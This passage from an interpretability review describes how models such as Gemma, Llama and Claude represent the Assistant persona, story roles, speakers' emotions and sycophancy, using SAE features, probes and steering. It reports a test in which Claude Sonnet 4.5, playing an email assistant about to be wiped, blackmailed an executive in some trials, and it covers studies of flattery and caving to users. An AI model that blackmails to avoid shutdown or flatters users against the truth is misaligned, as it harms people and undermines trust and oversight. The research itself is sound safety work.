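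The Assistant and all four roles share fewer features in later layers, with 24 at layer 9, 20 at layer 17 and 9 at layer 22, while features for particular subjects and manners of speaking become more numerous. The dog has features for "young child" and "cuteness", the teacher has one for "teacher", and the robot has several for machinery. Features for tone still look general-purpose, at least among the speakers tested. At layers 17 and 22, 94% of them also changed the model's replies consistently when the researchers used them to steer the model in its default character.

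### Features that bring out the Assistant

Only 8, 5 and 2 of the surviving features make the model's output more like the Assistant's when strengthened. For seven of these features, the table gives the percentage of samples in which each is active. Feature 3733 has no story figure because the researchers measured it at the word "you" in the user's message, and the story requests have no equivalent word.

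| Layer and feature | Effect when strengthened | Assistant | Janitor | Teacher | Robot | Dog | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17, no. 143 | Comforts and validates the user | 99.7 | 99.8 | 100 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 0 |
| 9, no. 2575 | Describes the speaker as an AI | 94.9 | 74.3 | 77.3 | 98.9 | 47.0 | 21.1 |
| 22, no. 794 | Describes the speaker as Google's Gemma | 86.2 | 11.0 | 22.2 | 67.7 | 28.4 | 0 |
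| 22, no. 1417 | Mentions having or processing a task | 71.2 | 6.1 | 22.2 | 90.5 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| 9, no. 3733 | Asks whether it can help | 52.9 | 66.8 | 49.7 | 24.2 | 5.7 | – |
| 9, no. 1697 | Turns a role into an overeager assistant | 82.5 | 7.0 | 16.8 | 2.3 | 11.1 | 2.2 |
| 9, no. 17452 | Describes how to write the story or play the role | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Danilov and colleagues divide these features into three subclasses. Six "trait" features, such as 143, give a role one of the Assistant's habits without changing the role's identity. Five "nature" features, such as 2575, change what the speaker claims to be. Four "summon" features, all at layer 9, replace the character with an Assistant who comments on the task. For instance, strengthening feature 17452 makes the model discuss how to portray an elven archivist instead of portraying her.

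Three of the summon features still worked after a role had spoken, but only if the steering covered part of a later user message. They seem to affect how the network processes a request. They aren't mainly active when the Assistant is speaking, and feature 17452 is active only when the user asks for a story. Steering a feature can therefore produce Assistant-like behaviour even if the feature doesn't represent the Assistant in normal use.

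The summon features also explain why stories account for 27% of the Assistant-inducing features' average activation at layer 9 but 0% at layers 17 and 22. Almost all of the 27% comes from summon features, which don't occur at the later layers. For the three nature features at layer 9, the story share is about 1%, so the drop doesn't show that stories start with the Assistant's features and lose them later.

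Another 7, 19 and 8 features are most active at the user's "you". Danilov and colleagues left them out of the comparison with stories because a story request doesn't address a character in this way. Two of these features bring out the Assistant, but neither is specific to it. Feature 3733, the offer of help, is active more often for the janitor than for the Assistant, so it may represent serving a customer. Feature 220 in layer 17 makes the speaker describe itself in terms close to those for an AI. It is active for the Assistant in 74% of samples and for the robot in 71%, but for the janitor in under 4%. So when the user writes "you", the network represents something about what kind of being the user is addressing.

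### Whether the core belongs to the Assistant

The filter against evenly active features makes the contrast with stories hard to interpret. It uses entropy, which measures how evenly a feature's activity is spread over the six categories in the table. If pᵢ is category *i*'s share of the total of the six percentages, the normalised entropy is

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ / ln 6

The entropy equals 1 when a feature is equally common in all six categories, and the researchers discarded features above 0.95. A feature that is always active for the Assistant and the four roles but never in stories has an entropy of about 0.90, so it would be kept. If it were also active in more than about 17% of stories, its entropy would exceed 0.95 and it would be discarded. The AI-identity feature, 2575, was just under the cutoff, with an entropy of about 0.949 calculated from the published percentages.

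The filter therefore removes the features most likely to be common to all three settings, before anyone counts the overlap. Some of these would be general-purpose features for grammar or conversation. Others could belong to the Assistant core itself, because the Assistant is arguably still the writer when a user asks for a story. Templeton and colleagues' weather question had the same weakness. Danilov and colleagues report the totals before and after all the filtering, but not how many features this filter removed. The results show that certain Assistant features are rare in stories, but they can't show that stories lack an Assistant core.

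The settings also differ in more than who is speaking. The Assistant and the roles answer the same emotional messages, or versions adapted to the role, while the story requests are different texts. Feature 143, which is associated with comforting the user, is active in nearly every sample where a user expresses an emotion and in no story. It could represent being told how someone feels, which isn't specific to the Assistant. Many of the later features are most active at the turn boundary, before any story character has spoken, so the comparison there is between preparing to answer a person and preparing to write fiction.

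The role test would require a story character to answer the same messages, but the study has no such condition. The paper also acknowledges that its data are synthetic, in English and focused on emotion.

The table gives mixed evidence on whether the roles keep a core. Of the eleven trait and nature features, only 143 is active in more than half of the samples for every role. Several others vary with the character, as one would expect if the network were selecting general features to suit each speaker. For example, the robot has more of the "task" feature than the Assistant does, and the dog has almost none. The best evidence for a retained core is 2575, an AI-related feature that is active in about three quarters of the samples for the human janitor and teacher.

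Steering supports this to some extent. Most of the trait features, and the nature features at layer 9, change the roles but not the characters in stories, though the later nature features do affect story characters. The researchers say that removing a single feature rarely changed the behaviour they associated with it. They attribute this to redundancy, since several features may carry the same information. Another possibility is that some features contribute little at their natural strength. Steering at twice the peak activation can't distinguish between these explanations.

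The last filter, the steering test, may also favour features that affect the reply over features that describe the user. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) distinguishes features whose activations match the input text from features that control the model's output. In Gemma 2 models, the input-matching features steered poorly even when they seemed relevant to the subject, so a feature that accurately recorded a user's distress could fail the test.

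The Llama results make it unlikely that the pattern is specific to one model or one set of SAEs. But the researchers reused the same dataset and entropy filter, so the repetition doesn't address these objections. The two models also have four and eight billion parameters, far fewer than production models are thought to have.

### Immersive simulation mode

The features that most sharply distinguish the Assistant from the assigned roles make text more literary and have little to do with being an assistant. Danilov and colleagues found that weakening 11 of these narrative features brings back the Assistant's manner. They 	describe two at layer 9 as parts of what they call immersive simulation mode, in which the model writes as a character instead of describing one. The table gives the percentage of samples in which each of the two is active at least once. The last column covers samples in which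 the model continued an opening without being asked for a story.

| Feature | Assistant | Janitor | Teacher | Robot | Dog | Requested story | Continued story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, no. 4360 | 7.7 | 100 | 98.3 | 90.8 | 96.7 | 100 | 20.5 |
| Gemma, no. 133 | 4.3 | 100 | 45.0 | 97.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama, no. 101460 | 0 | 100 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 100 | 100 | 85.8 |

Feature 4360 is active on 1–3% of tokens, at the start of an immersive reply, while feature 133 stays active over long stretches of a character's speech. In one test, the model plays an elven archivist. Its normal reply describes her adjusting her spectacles amid the scent of old parchment before she introduces herself. When feature 133 is reduced, she begins, "Okay, hello! I'm Lyra, and I'm the archivist here."

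To measure the effect inside the network, the researchers ran 40 neutral prompts with and without a role and used the difference between the average activations as an axis. They steered the 11 narrative features much more gently than before, at no more than half the typical peak. Strengthening the features moved the network towards the roles, and weakening them moved it towards the Assistant. Each feature's effect, at the layer where it was largest, exceeded that of random SAE features by 1.0 to 3.7 standard deviations, after adjusting for how closely each direction already aligned with the axis.

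Most of the reported p-values are below one in a million, but they only indicate that a feature's effect is consistent across the 40 prompts. If the effects of random features follow a normal distribution, about one in six random features would have a larger effect than the weakest one reported.

Users can trigger the mode without asking for a role. In the Assistant setting, feature 133 was active most often when users expressed stress (23%) or anger (16.2%). Playful messages triggered it in about 6% of cases. One user called the model a "wise digital oracle", and Gemma began its reply by adjusting its "digital spectacles". In a less dramatic case, Gemma offered to take a deep breath together with a stressed user who couldn't choose a yoga mat. Its reply still opened by telling the user to breathe when the feature's activation was reduced.

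The researchers also ran ten-turn conversations from 12 emotional and 12 neutral openings. In the emotional conversations, Gemma's feature 133 was active from the first turn, at an average of 72% of its level in the roles. Llama's feature started at zero and reached its level in the roles by the fourth turn. Both features stayed almost inactive after neutral openings. In three of the emotional conversations, Llama kept giving safety refusals even though the feature was active, so the mode alone doesn't determine the model's behaviour.

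This was a small pilot, and its design made the result more likely. The researchers chose the emotional openings because those openings activated the feature in Gemma. They also told the language model playing the user to stay in the same mood, to keep speaking as if the AI had a body if the opening had done so, and to deepen the immersion. A user who writes like this comes close to asking the AI to play a role.

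The pattern fits a general-purpose feature for immersive writing better than one for dialogue with an AI, though the study didn't test the feature on published novels. Danilov and colleagues found no feature that imposes only the Assistant's style, and they suggest that this style is what remains when the immersive mode is off. They may be right, but the penalty on frequently active features in Gemma Scope 2's training could also have kept such a feature from appearing.

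### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had already reported a similar contrast in three larger open-weight chat models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). They asked each model to play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts and leviathans, and to answer the same 240 questions in each role. After excluding replies that didn't take on the role, they averaged the residual stream over each character's replies. They then looked for the direction along which these averages differed most.

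In all three models, that direction runs from fantastical or dramatic characters, such as bards and tricksters, to analysts, reviewers and consultants. The default Assistant lies almost at the analyst end. The order of the characters is very similar across the models, with correlations above 0.92. To get a direction that other researchers could reproduce, Lu and colleagues subtracted the average of the role vectors from the Assistant's average and called the result the Assistant Axis. It is a probe in this report's terms because they chose the contrast in advance.

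Steering away from the Assistant made the models more likely to adopt another identity. When a prompt told Qwen that it was a debugger and asked its name, the unsteered model answered that it was Qwen, while the steered model claimed to be Alex Carter, a developer with over ten years of experience. Steering further in this direction often produced mystical prose. Steering towards the Assistant made the models less likely to give harmful answers when a prompt assigned them a malicious character.

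The axis at least partly predates chat training. When Lu and colleagues fed the Gemma chat model's replies to its base model, they found nearly the same main directions of variation. They also used the axis from the Gemma and Llama chat models to steer the corresponding base models. The steered models more often completed "My job is to" with descriptions of supportive professions such as therapist and consultant. These results support Anthropic's persona selection model over the view that chat training creates the Assistant from scratch.

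The models also moved along the axis during conversations. Lu and colleagues had other language models play users in 100 conversations per subject, each up to 15 turns long. Coding and writing kept the models near the Assistant end, while therapy-like talks and discussions of AI consciousness moved them away. The latest user message accounted for 53–77% of the variation in the model's position, but was a poor predictor of how far the model had moved since its last reply.

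To limit this drift, the researchers set a minimum for how far the residual stream extends towards the Assistant:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here *h* is the residual-stream vector, *v* is the axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is how far *h* extends along *v*, and τ is the minimum for that value. If *v* has length one, τ is 5 and *h* extends only 3 units, the rule adds 2 units of *v*. If *h* already extends 6 units, nothing changes. Applying the rule at several layers cut harmful answers to the malicious-character prompts by nearly 60% without lowering the models' scores on ability tests. Lu and colleagues note that none of their models is a frontier model and that simulated users may not behave like real ones.

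Danilov and colleagues regard immersive simulation mode as a feature-level correlate of this drift. Both studies find that literary, theatrical text lies at the opposite end from the Assistant and that emotional users can move the model toward that end. The link is indirect, because Danilov and colleagues built their own axis in a different model and didn't test their features on the three models Lu and colleagues used.

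The axis also can't be used to confirm that roles keep an Assistant core, because subtracting the average role from the Assistant cancels whatever they have in common. Lu and colleagues' behavioural results are more relevant. When told to act as a lawyer or a researcher, the unsteered models typically took on the work but still called themselves AI, as one would expect if an AI-identity feature stayed active. The 50 roles in that test were all close to the Assistant, so the finding may not extend to more distant roles, such as a dog or a janitor.

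### Other comparisons across speakers

In a five-week course project, Demir (2026) compared roles by their SAE features in Gemma 3 27B, a larger relative of the model Danilov and colleagues studied. The roles again varied most along a line from assistant-like to theatrical, and conversations that drifted along the Assistant Axis also drifted along this line. An SAE is trained to reconstruct the activations, so a pattern this large should carry over to its features. The agreement doesn't show whether the pattern comes from a few specialised features or many general ones.

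Murugan, in *Persona Subgraphs*, traced the features that eight personas use in Gemma-2-2B. On average, two personas shared 21.3% of their combined features. Each persona also had between 620 and 1,369 features of its own, concentrated in layers 21 to 24. This concentration agrees with the finding that speakers diverge in later layers, but the numbers do not clearly show a small core. The shared features could be for grammar as easily as for an assistant.

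The choice of tokens can also affect which features a method finds. *Improving LLM Reasoning through Interpretable Role-Playing Steering* (2025) looked for role-play features by comparing the same question with and without a role instruction. It averaged over the text but left out punctuation and stop words (very common words, usually including "you" and "I"). Danilov and colleagues took many of their measurements at such words, so the two methods could identify quite different features for the same role.

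None of these comparisons separates "the Assistant" from "whoever is speaking now". *Slot Machines* (2026) examined that distinction by having a user and an assistant take turns describing people or things, and examining how the network stored the descriptions. The network used separate representations for the current description and the previous one, which helped it keep track of who had said what. Neither representation was tied to the user or the assistant, and each held information from either speaker depending on whose turn it was. The only sign that the network treated the two speakers differently was that information from the user lasted further into later turns.

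User and Assistant turns do differ in other respects. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) reports that a dictionary trained only on Assistant turns reconstructs user turns 1.5 to 3 times less accurately. This could be because users and assistants typically write different things. But to keep track of who said what, the network in *Slot Machines* seems to use a general scheme for the current and previous speakers, which would work equally well for two characters in a novel.

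## Varying each speaker's emotion separately

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sofroniew and colleagues found a scheme for emotions similar to the one in *Slot Machines*. Their 171 emotion vectors are averages over labelled stories, not dictionary features, so they can show whether the user's anger and the Assistant's anger lie along the same direction, but not whether a dictionary would have a separate feature for an angry user.

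Researchers who build probes can control what varies. In an ordinary chat, a sad user usually gets a sympathetic reply, so a feature that is active throughout could represent either party's emotion. To separate the two, Sofroniew and colleagues specified each party's emotion independently and had a language model write the conversations.

### Building and testing the vectors

Each vector is the average residual stream over Claude's stories about one emotion, minus the average over all the emotions. The researchers told Claude never to use the emotion word or a direct synonym in the stories, so the vectors shouldn't just record the word. To measure an emotion at a token, the researchers compared the residual stream with the emotion's vector, usually at a layer about two thirds of the way through the network.

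The vectors respond to the meaning of a passage, not just its wording. In one test, two versions of a user's message differ only in how much Tylenol the user reports taking, 1,000 mg or a life-threatening 8,000 mg. In both, the user reports feeling great and asks for more. In later layers, the "terrified" vector is more active for the larger dose, even on the cheerful user's own words. Activity during the user's message therefore doesn't always represent what the user feels. Sofroniew and colleagues say the vectors track the "operative" emotion, the one most relevant to processing the current text and predicting what comes next.

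The vectors also affect what the Assistant does. In one scenario, an earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 plays a company's email assistant that is about to be wiped and discovers that the executive in charge is having an affair. The unsteered model blackmailed him in 22% of trials. Adding the "desperate" vector, at 5% of the residual stream's average length, raised this to 72%, while subtracting it or adding "calm" lowered it to zero. Steering with emotion vectors also changed how often Claude flattered users. Since the vectors come from stories about fictional people, these experiments are good evidence that general-purpose directions influence the Assistant's behaviour.

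The arrangement of the vectors resembles the way people rate emotions. The main direction of variation among them has a correlation of 0.81 with human ratings of valence (how pleasant an emotion is), and the second has a correlation of 0.66 with ratings of arousal (how intense it is). Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the procedure on the base version of Gemma 2 27B and found correlations of 0.72 and 0.67. The arousal result held only in late layers and only when all 171 emotions were included, so Hollowell doesn't count it as replicated. A base model has had no chat training, so at least in Gemma this arrangement doesn't depend on learning to play the Assistant.

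However, the arrangement is weak evidence about how the network processes emotions. Hollowell found a valence correlation of 0.48 in the token embeddings, the fixed vectors that represent each token before the network takes context into account. Sofroniew and colleagues had expected something like this and treat the geometry as a sanity check.

Hollowell also looked for the tokens in ordinary text that activate each vector most strongly. For at least 52% of the vectors, the strongest activation was on a token with no conceptual content of its own. When a passage contained the vector's emotion word, the activation peaked on that word only 6.1% of the time. Labelling these vectors from their single most active tokens would therefore often produce wrong labels, as with the turn-boundary features in Llama and Qwen.

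Emotion vectors also depend on who wrote the stories used to extract them. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors from two small chat models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, using stories written by each model. Valence correlations reached 0.76 and 0.83. Arousal correlations reached 0.45 with Gemma's stories but only 0.21 with Apertus's, and both models showed this difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the texts for its own vectors, including the dialogues used to separate the two speakers' emotions, so those vectors may partly reflect Claude's writing habits.

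### The user's message and the start of the reply

Before building separate probes for the two speakers, Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether the story-based vectors change when the turn passes from the user to the Assistant. They wrote eight prompts in which the user's emotion differs from the one a fitting reply would express. For example, one user plans to drive through the night after more than 24 hours without sleep, and another is nervous about AI systems. Each prompt ends by asking what Claude thinks. They measured the vectors at the full stop before that question and again at the colon after "Assistant".

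The vectors' activity at the full stop in the user's message had a correlation of only 0.11 with their activity at the colon. The "loving" vector was substantially more active at the colon on all eight prompts, which the researchers take as preparation for a caring reply. They then had Claude write the first 20 tokens of each reply and averaged the vectors' activity over them. Activity at the colon had a correlation of 0.87 with activity in the reply, compared with 0.59 for activity at the full stop.

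So the same vector can represent the user's emotion during the user's turn and the Assistant's at the start of the reply. However, eight prompts is a small sample, and some of the 0.87 correlation may come from patterns that don't depend on the user. If "loving" is high at the colon and in the reply for every prompt, that alone would raise a correlation calculated across many emotions.

The three correlations also probably come from different selections of data. If they came from the same measurements, the full stop and the colon together would account for at least 98% of the variation in the reply's emotion, which is implausible for two tokens. Comparing 0.87 with 0.59 is still informative, but 0.11 may describe a different group of emotions.

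One of the study's longer transcripts shows the same change of speaker. A user is wildly excited to be talking to an AI, and the Assistant answers warmly. The "happy" vector is active for both, while "calm" is almost inactive on the user's message but active at the colon and during the reply. These activations don't show how the network represents the user's emotion while the Assistant is speaking. Replying well still requires that information, but the vectors now mainly represent the Assistant's own emotion.

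### Four kinds of probe

To find the missing information, Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude write dialogues of six to ten exchanges between a person and an AI. They chose each party's emotion at random, so an excited person might talk to a melancholy AI. They asked Claude to make both emotions evident without naming them. They then changed the labels to "Human" and "Assistant" and averaged the activations separately for each combination of speaker and emotion.

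| Whose emotion | Measured on the Human's turns | Measured on the Assistant's turns |
|---|---|---|
| The Human's | Present speaker | Other speaker |
| The Assistant's | Other speaker | Present speaker |

For instance, the probe for the Human's anger on the Assistant's turns comes from everything the Assistant writes in dialogues with an angry Human. The Assistant's own emotion varies at random across those dialogues, so its effects should largely cancel out, leaving the effect of the Human's anger while the Assistant is speaking.

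The researchers found that the two probes for the Human's anger differed, while the probes for the Human and the Assistant were similar. If the network reserved certain directions for the user's emotions, we would expect the opposite, because the two probes for the Human's anger concern the same person.

| Probes compared | Expected if directions belong to the user | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Human's emotion on the Human's turns and on the Assistant's turns | Similar | Nearly orthogonal |
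| Each speaker's emotion on that speaker's own turns | Different | Highly similar |
| Each speaker's emotion on the other speaker's turns | Different | Highly similar |

If the user is angry and the Assistant is calm, the network represents "present speaker angry" and "other speaker calm" while the user speaks. When the Assistant begins its reply, these become "present speaker calm" and "other speaker angry". No direction represents "user angry" throughout, so the network can only identify who is angry by combining the emotion with information about whose turn it is.

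The near-orthogonality means little by itself, since two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. The agreement between the Human and Assistant probes is much less likely to arise by chance. The researchers also compared how similar each emotion was to every other, first among the present-speaker probes and then among the other-speaker probes. The two patterns were very similar, as though the network represented the same relationships between emotions twice, along different directions.

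The researchers then repeated the analysis with the speakers renamed "Person 1" and "Person 2", presenting the dialogues both on their own and as a story the Assistant tells at a user's request. Both versions produced probes highly similar to the originals. This result counts against a dedicated set of emotion representations for users, because a direction reserved for the user should not represent Person 1's feelings in a story. The experiment also provides the comparison missing from the feature study of Gemma 3, since the speakers' words stay the same while the labels change.

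Renaming the speakers doesn't fully test the effect of role, however, because Claude originally wrote the lines for a person and an AI, and their content may still reveal which is which. The present-speaker result has independent support because those probes resemble the vectors from stories about ordinary people. For the other-speaker probes, the comparison without role labels reuses the same lines. Dialogues written for two people from the start, such as a nurse and a patient, would be a better test.

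The method could also miss a small user-specific part. Two directions with a cosine similarity of 0.9 would count as highly similar, but each would still have a component perpendicular to the other that is 0.44 times its own length. Sofroniew and colleagues accept that Claude may have Assistant-specific representations that they didn't identify.

A permanent marker for "this speaker is the user" would be even harder to detect this way. If the researchers subtracted the average across emotions, as they did for the stories, they would have removed anything that stays the same whatever the user feels. The experiment is strong evidence against separate emotions for users and assistants, but it provides little evidence about whether a small core tracks their roles. The third candidate answer, in which such a core draws on general features for everything else, remains possible.

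The story-based and present-speaker probes also disagree on "calm" and "loving", two emotions that matter for the Assistant. Across a set of scenarios, each emotion's activity on one type of probe accounted for an average of 66% of the variation in its activity on the other, but the agreement was much weaker for these two. The researchers suggest that people may express them differently in dialogue and in stories. "Loving" was the vector that rose at the colon on all eight prompts, so the evidence that Claude prepares a caring reply may depend on the choice of probe.

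### Reactions to the other speaker

In an appendix to the study, Sofroniew and colleagues explore whether the other-speaker probes also influence how the present speaker reacts. They gave Claude the message "Hi, Claude." and steered its reply with the probes for the Human's emotion on the Assistant's turns. They tried twelve emotions, then looked more closely at six that had clear effects. For each of the six, the table lists the present-speaker emotions with the closest directions and their cosine similarities.

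| Other speaker's emotion | Closest emotions in the present speaker | Steered reply |
|---|---|---|
| Angry | Sorry (0.36), guilty (0.34), docile (0.33) | Apologises for an inconvenience |
| Afraid | Valiant (0.27), paranoid (0.25), vigilant (0.22) | Tells the user they are safe |
| Nervous | Impatient (0.33), grumpy (0.32), irritated (0.30) | Tells the user not to worry and offers help |
| Proud | Amazed (0.29), surprised (0.29), thankful (0.27) | Asks about an interview and congratulates the user |
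| Happy | Astonished (0.30), disgusted (0.29), horrified (0.27) | Makes a cheerful offer of help |
| Loving | Grief-stricken (0.30), heartbroken (0.26), overwhelmed (0.23) | Talks about missing a woman who was kind to the speaker |

Steering with the matching present-speaker probes had a different effect. With the "afraid" probe, for example, Claude begged for help instead of offering reassurance. The other-speaker probes therefore do more than record the user's mood, at least when the researchers strengthen them artificially.

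The evidence that these reactions form a consistent system is weaker. The "angry" row makes sense throughout, but the emotions closest to "nervous" are impatient and grumpy, yet the steered reply is kind. Disgust and horror are odd reactions to someone else's happiness. The researchers interpret the "loving" reply as compassion, although it reads more like grief for a third person. Steering with the probe for a surprised user, one of the other six emotions, made Claude welcome the user to a luxury car dealership.

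The apology could also have a simpler explanation. Someone who writes dialogue for an angry human will tend to make the AI a little apologetic, even when the instructions give the AI another emotion. The average over those turns would then contain some of the "sorry" direction, and adding that average would produce an apology even if it didn't represent the user's anger. Sofroniew and colleagues raise the same general concern, that Claude may have followed the instructions better when the two emotions suited each other. One could test this explanation by removing the "sorry" and "guilty" components from the probe and steering with what remains.

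For each emotion in the other speaker, the researchers also averaged the arousal of the present-speaker emotions, giving more weight to those with similar directions. Across the whole set of emotions, high arousal in one speaker tended to go with low arousal in the other (correlation −0.47). Valence showed no such relationship (0.07). The researchers suggest that the network may contain circuits for regulating emotion in a conversation, with one speaker becoming calmer as the other becomes more agitated.

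If such circuits exist, they would be the closest thing in this study to a subsystem, because representations of one party's feelings would influence those of the other. But similarity between directions doesn't show that one causes the other during an ordinary conversation. Since the same probes apply to Person 1 and Person 2, the circuits would probably serve conversation in general.

### The search for a lasting emotional state

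People who receive terrible news usually stay sad while they talk about something else. The emotion vectors don't persist in this way, so Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a probe that would reveal a character's emotion at every token. They created scenarios that first describe how a character feels and then show the character expressing the emotion, hiding it or talking about something else. They trained a classifier on activations from that character's turns to identify which of 15 emotions the character felt.

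| What the character does | Accuracy on held-out examples |
|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion naturally | 71.3% |
| Hides it behind a different emotion | 76.0% |
| Talks about a neutral subject | 38.6% |
| Writes a story with a different emotion | 76.0% |
| Discusses someone else's emotion | 82.6% |

Guessing would give 6.7%. But the probe did much worse outside these scenarios. When the researchers ran it on a large collection of ordinary documents, its activations were very low, and the highest-scoring passages had little recognisable emotion. They concluded that the probe may have learned quirks of the training examples.

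The way the researchers made the examples supports this explanation. In four of the conditions, a language model wrote the character's words from instructions that named the character's real emotion. That emotion could have influenced the wording, even when the instructions said to hide it. In the neutral condition, the researchers used existing everyday dialogues and generated only the introduction, so the character's words couldn't contain clues to the emotion. Accuracy fell to 38.6%, which is still almost six times chance, so the activations retained some information from the introduction.

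Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that any lasting state may have a nonlinear form, which this kind of probe can't read, or may be recalled through attention. Attention lets each token use information from earlier tokens. Each earlier position has a key, which the network uses to find relevant positions, and a value, which contains the information it can copy from that position. The user's distress could therefore remain stored where the user described it, and the network could retrieve it whenever the reply required it.

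Two other experiments fit this idea. In the first, 16 scenarios described two people with different emotions and then mentioned each of them again. At a word such as "her", activation of the vector for that person's emotion was low in early layers and rose in later ones, while activation for the other person's emotion stayed low. In the second, a user says that a marriage has been going either "really good" or "really hard", and then describes the same anniversary party. Some of the difference between the two versions persisted in late layers during the identical sentence about the party, and the difference in "happy" was especially large at the colon before the reply.

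Retrieval would also complicate the search for features about users. An ordinary dictionary breaks down the activations at one token position at a time. If the network retrieves information about the user's distress only at the positions where that information is used, the dictionary may contain no feature that stays active while the user is upset. Failing to find such a feature wouldn't mean that the information was unavailable to the network.

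During the search, Sofroniew and colleagues did find vectors for emotions that the context implies but the speaker doesn't express. They call these emotion deflection vectors. The anger deflection vector is active when people insist "I am not angry", and steering towards the fear deflection vector made a threatened character claim that he wasn't afraid of anything. When users insulted Claude, the anger deflection vector was active during its calm reply. It was inactive when users described someone else's cruelty and Claude openly expressed its negative reaction.

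The researchers argue against reading this as a sign of hidden anger. Steering with deflection vectors had little or no effect on blackmail, whereas a vector for real but hidden anger might be expected to increase it. The vectors are also active on some strongly positive prompts, which the researchers can't explain. They built the vectors from dialogues between fictional people, such as an employee who hides his desperation after missing a promotion. As with the other emotion vectors, the model seems to use the same directions for the Assistant as for any other character.

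### Dictionary features for emotion

Wes Gurnee, one of the researchers, examined emotion-related dictionary features early in the project, but the published experiments use averaged vectors. The evidence from features comes from other models. *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (2025) used SAEs from two families of open-weight models, including the chat version of Llama 3 8B. Its emotion features predicted how people rate words in several languages and could steer the emotional tone of the models' output. Sofroniew and colleagues note that these features, like their own vectors, are organised by valence and arousal.

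Features and probes therefore agree on how emotions are arranged. This isn't evidence that they agree on which speaker has an emotion, because a person's rating of a word such as "furious" doesn't depend on who in a conversation is furious. Templeton and colleagues' experiment on John, who wants to be alone, comes a little closer to testing this, but its prompt had only one character. *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?* (2026) uses SAEs to study how language models infer emotions, but in a dialogue the network must also keep track of which person has each emotion.

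The probe for "other speaker angry" could be a mixture of dictionary features for insults, complaints and upcoming apologies, all of which are also active in novels. Or an SAE could learn a feature for an angry user that is hard to see in the average because the feature contributes only a small part of it.

Researchers could help decide between these possibilities in an open-weight model by running the same dialogues through the Gemma Scope 2 chat dictionaries and looking for features that follow one person's anger as the turns alternate. If the pattern in Claude carries over, the features active when the user is angry on the user's turn should also be active when the Assistant is angry on its own turn. A different set should become active when the turn passes to the other speaker. A feature that followed the user's anger through both turns, but not Person 1's anger in a conversation between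 two people, would be evidence for a dedicated representation of the user.

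## Steering experiments on flattery and agreement

Flattery is directed at someone, so if the network has a dedicated subsystem for dealing with users, the features behind flattery should belong to it. Researchers usually study flattery as a form of sycophancy, which means pleasing the user at the expense of accuracy or good judgement. Sycophancy covers several behaviours, including praise, agreement and warmth. A single feature that drove all of them would be a good candidate for part of that subsystem. If each depends on different features, the network may be using the same features it uses when one character in a novel flatters another.

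As a made-up example, a user says they have run restaurants for twenty years and plan to open a soup bar. They expect to sell 50 bowls a day at £4 each, with ingredients costing £3 a bowl and rent of £2,000 a month, and conclude that the bar will make a profit. In a 30-day month, it would earn £1,500 after ingredients and lose £500 even before wages. The Assistant could be sycophantic in at least four ways:

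- Praising the user, for instance by calling them a brilliant entrepreneur.
- Agreeing with the false claim that the bar will make a profit.
- Pointing out the loss, then giving way when the user replies, "Are you sure?"
- Being so warm about the plan that the user could miss the correction.

The next section, on attribution graphs, covers a related behaviour in which the model works backwards from an answer the user has suggested.

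### Warmth and harshness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew and colleagues studied warmth with the emotion vectors they had made from Claude's stories. They used a hand-written sycophancy test that Anthropic had run on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which users make claims that are very unlikely to be true. One user believes their late grandfather communicates by flickering the lights, and another claims to have solved ageing. A good reply disagrees without being needlessly harsh, so they scored sycophancy and harshness separately.

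The "loving" vector was most active in the supportive parts of Claude's replies and less active where Claude gently disagreed. In steering experiments, adding the "happy", "loving" or "calm" vector made Claude more sycophantic, while subtracting any of them made it less sycophantic but harsher. Adding the "desperate", "angry" or "afraid" vector made Claude harsher, with mixed effects on sycophancy.

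In one example, a user believed that their paintings predicted the future. Without steering, Claude politely explained that people remember coincidences and forget misses, and it proposed sealing a dated painting with a witness. With "loving" added at 10% of the residual stream's average length, Claude suggested that the user had "extraordinary intuition" and called the paintings a gift. Subtracting the same amount of "loving" made the normal reply blunter. Subtracting "calm" instead made the reply less sycophantic but no better, because Claude swore at the user, declared that they were having a breakdown and demanded that they see a psychiatrist immediately.

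Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes a similar trade-off found by another method. Researchers exaggerated the difference between the model's predictions and those of earlier versions. This made its responses blunter, and they sometimes began by offering users a "reality check". Anthropic suggests that training against sycophancy could make a model rude if taken too far.

Like the blackmail experiment, these results show general-purpose directions influencing the Assistant, but they provide less evidence about whether the four behaviours share a mechanism. Sofroniew and colleagues write that users in the steering test respond to an earlier reply, and Claude can hold its position or give in, but the painting example is a single message. The sycophancy score may therefore combine warmth with giving in.

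### Praise and two kinds of agreement

In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) tested praise and agreement separately. They also distinguished sycophantic agreement, where the model repeats a user's false claim, from genuine agreement, where the claim is true. For example, a user might say that 18 − 12 is 5 and ask what the model thinks. They used arithmetic problems and eight sets of simple facts, and kept only questions that the model answered correctly when the user suggested no answer, so that a wrong answer reflected sycophancy rather than ignorance.

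They built a probe for each behaviour from the difference in average activations between replies with and without it. In Qwen3-30B, an open-weight chat model, the directions for genuine and sycophantic agreement were almost identical in layers 2 to 10, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. By layer 25 it had fallen to about 0.07, though it rose somewhat from layer 30. The praise direction stayed nearly perpendicular to both, with similarities below 0.2. They found the same pattern in four other models, including one with 70 billion parameters.

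They then steered three models along each direction. The table gives the change in the intended behaviour, averaged across layers, in percentage points. The largest change in either of the other two behaviours is in brackets.

| Direction steered | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 (1.0) | 10.4 (1.5) | 7.1 (0.6) |
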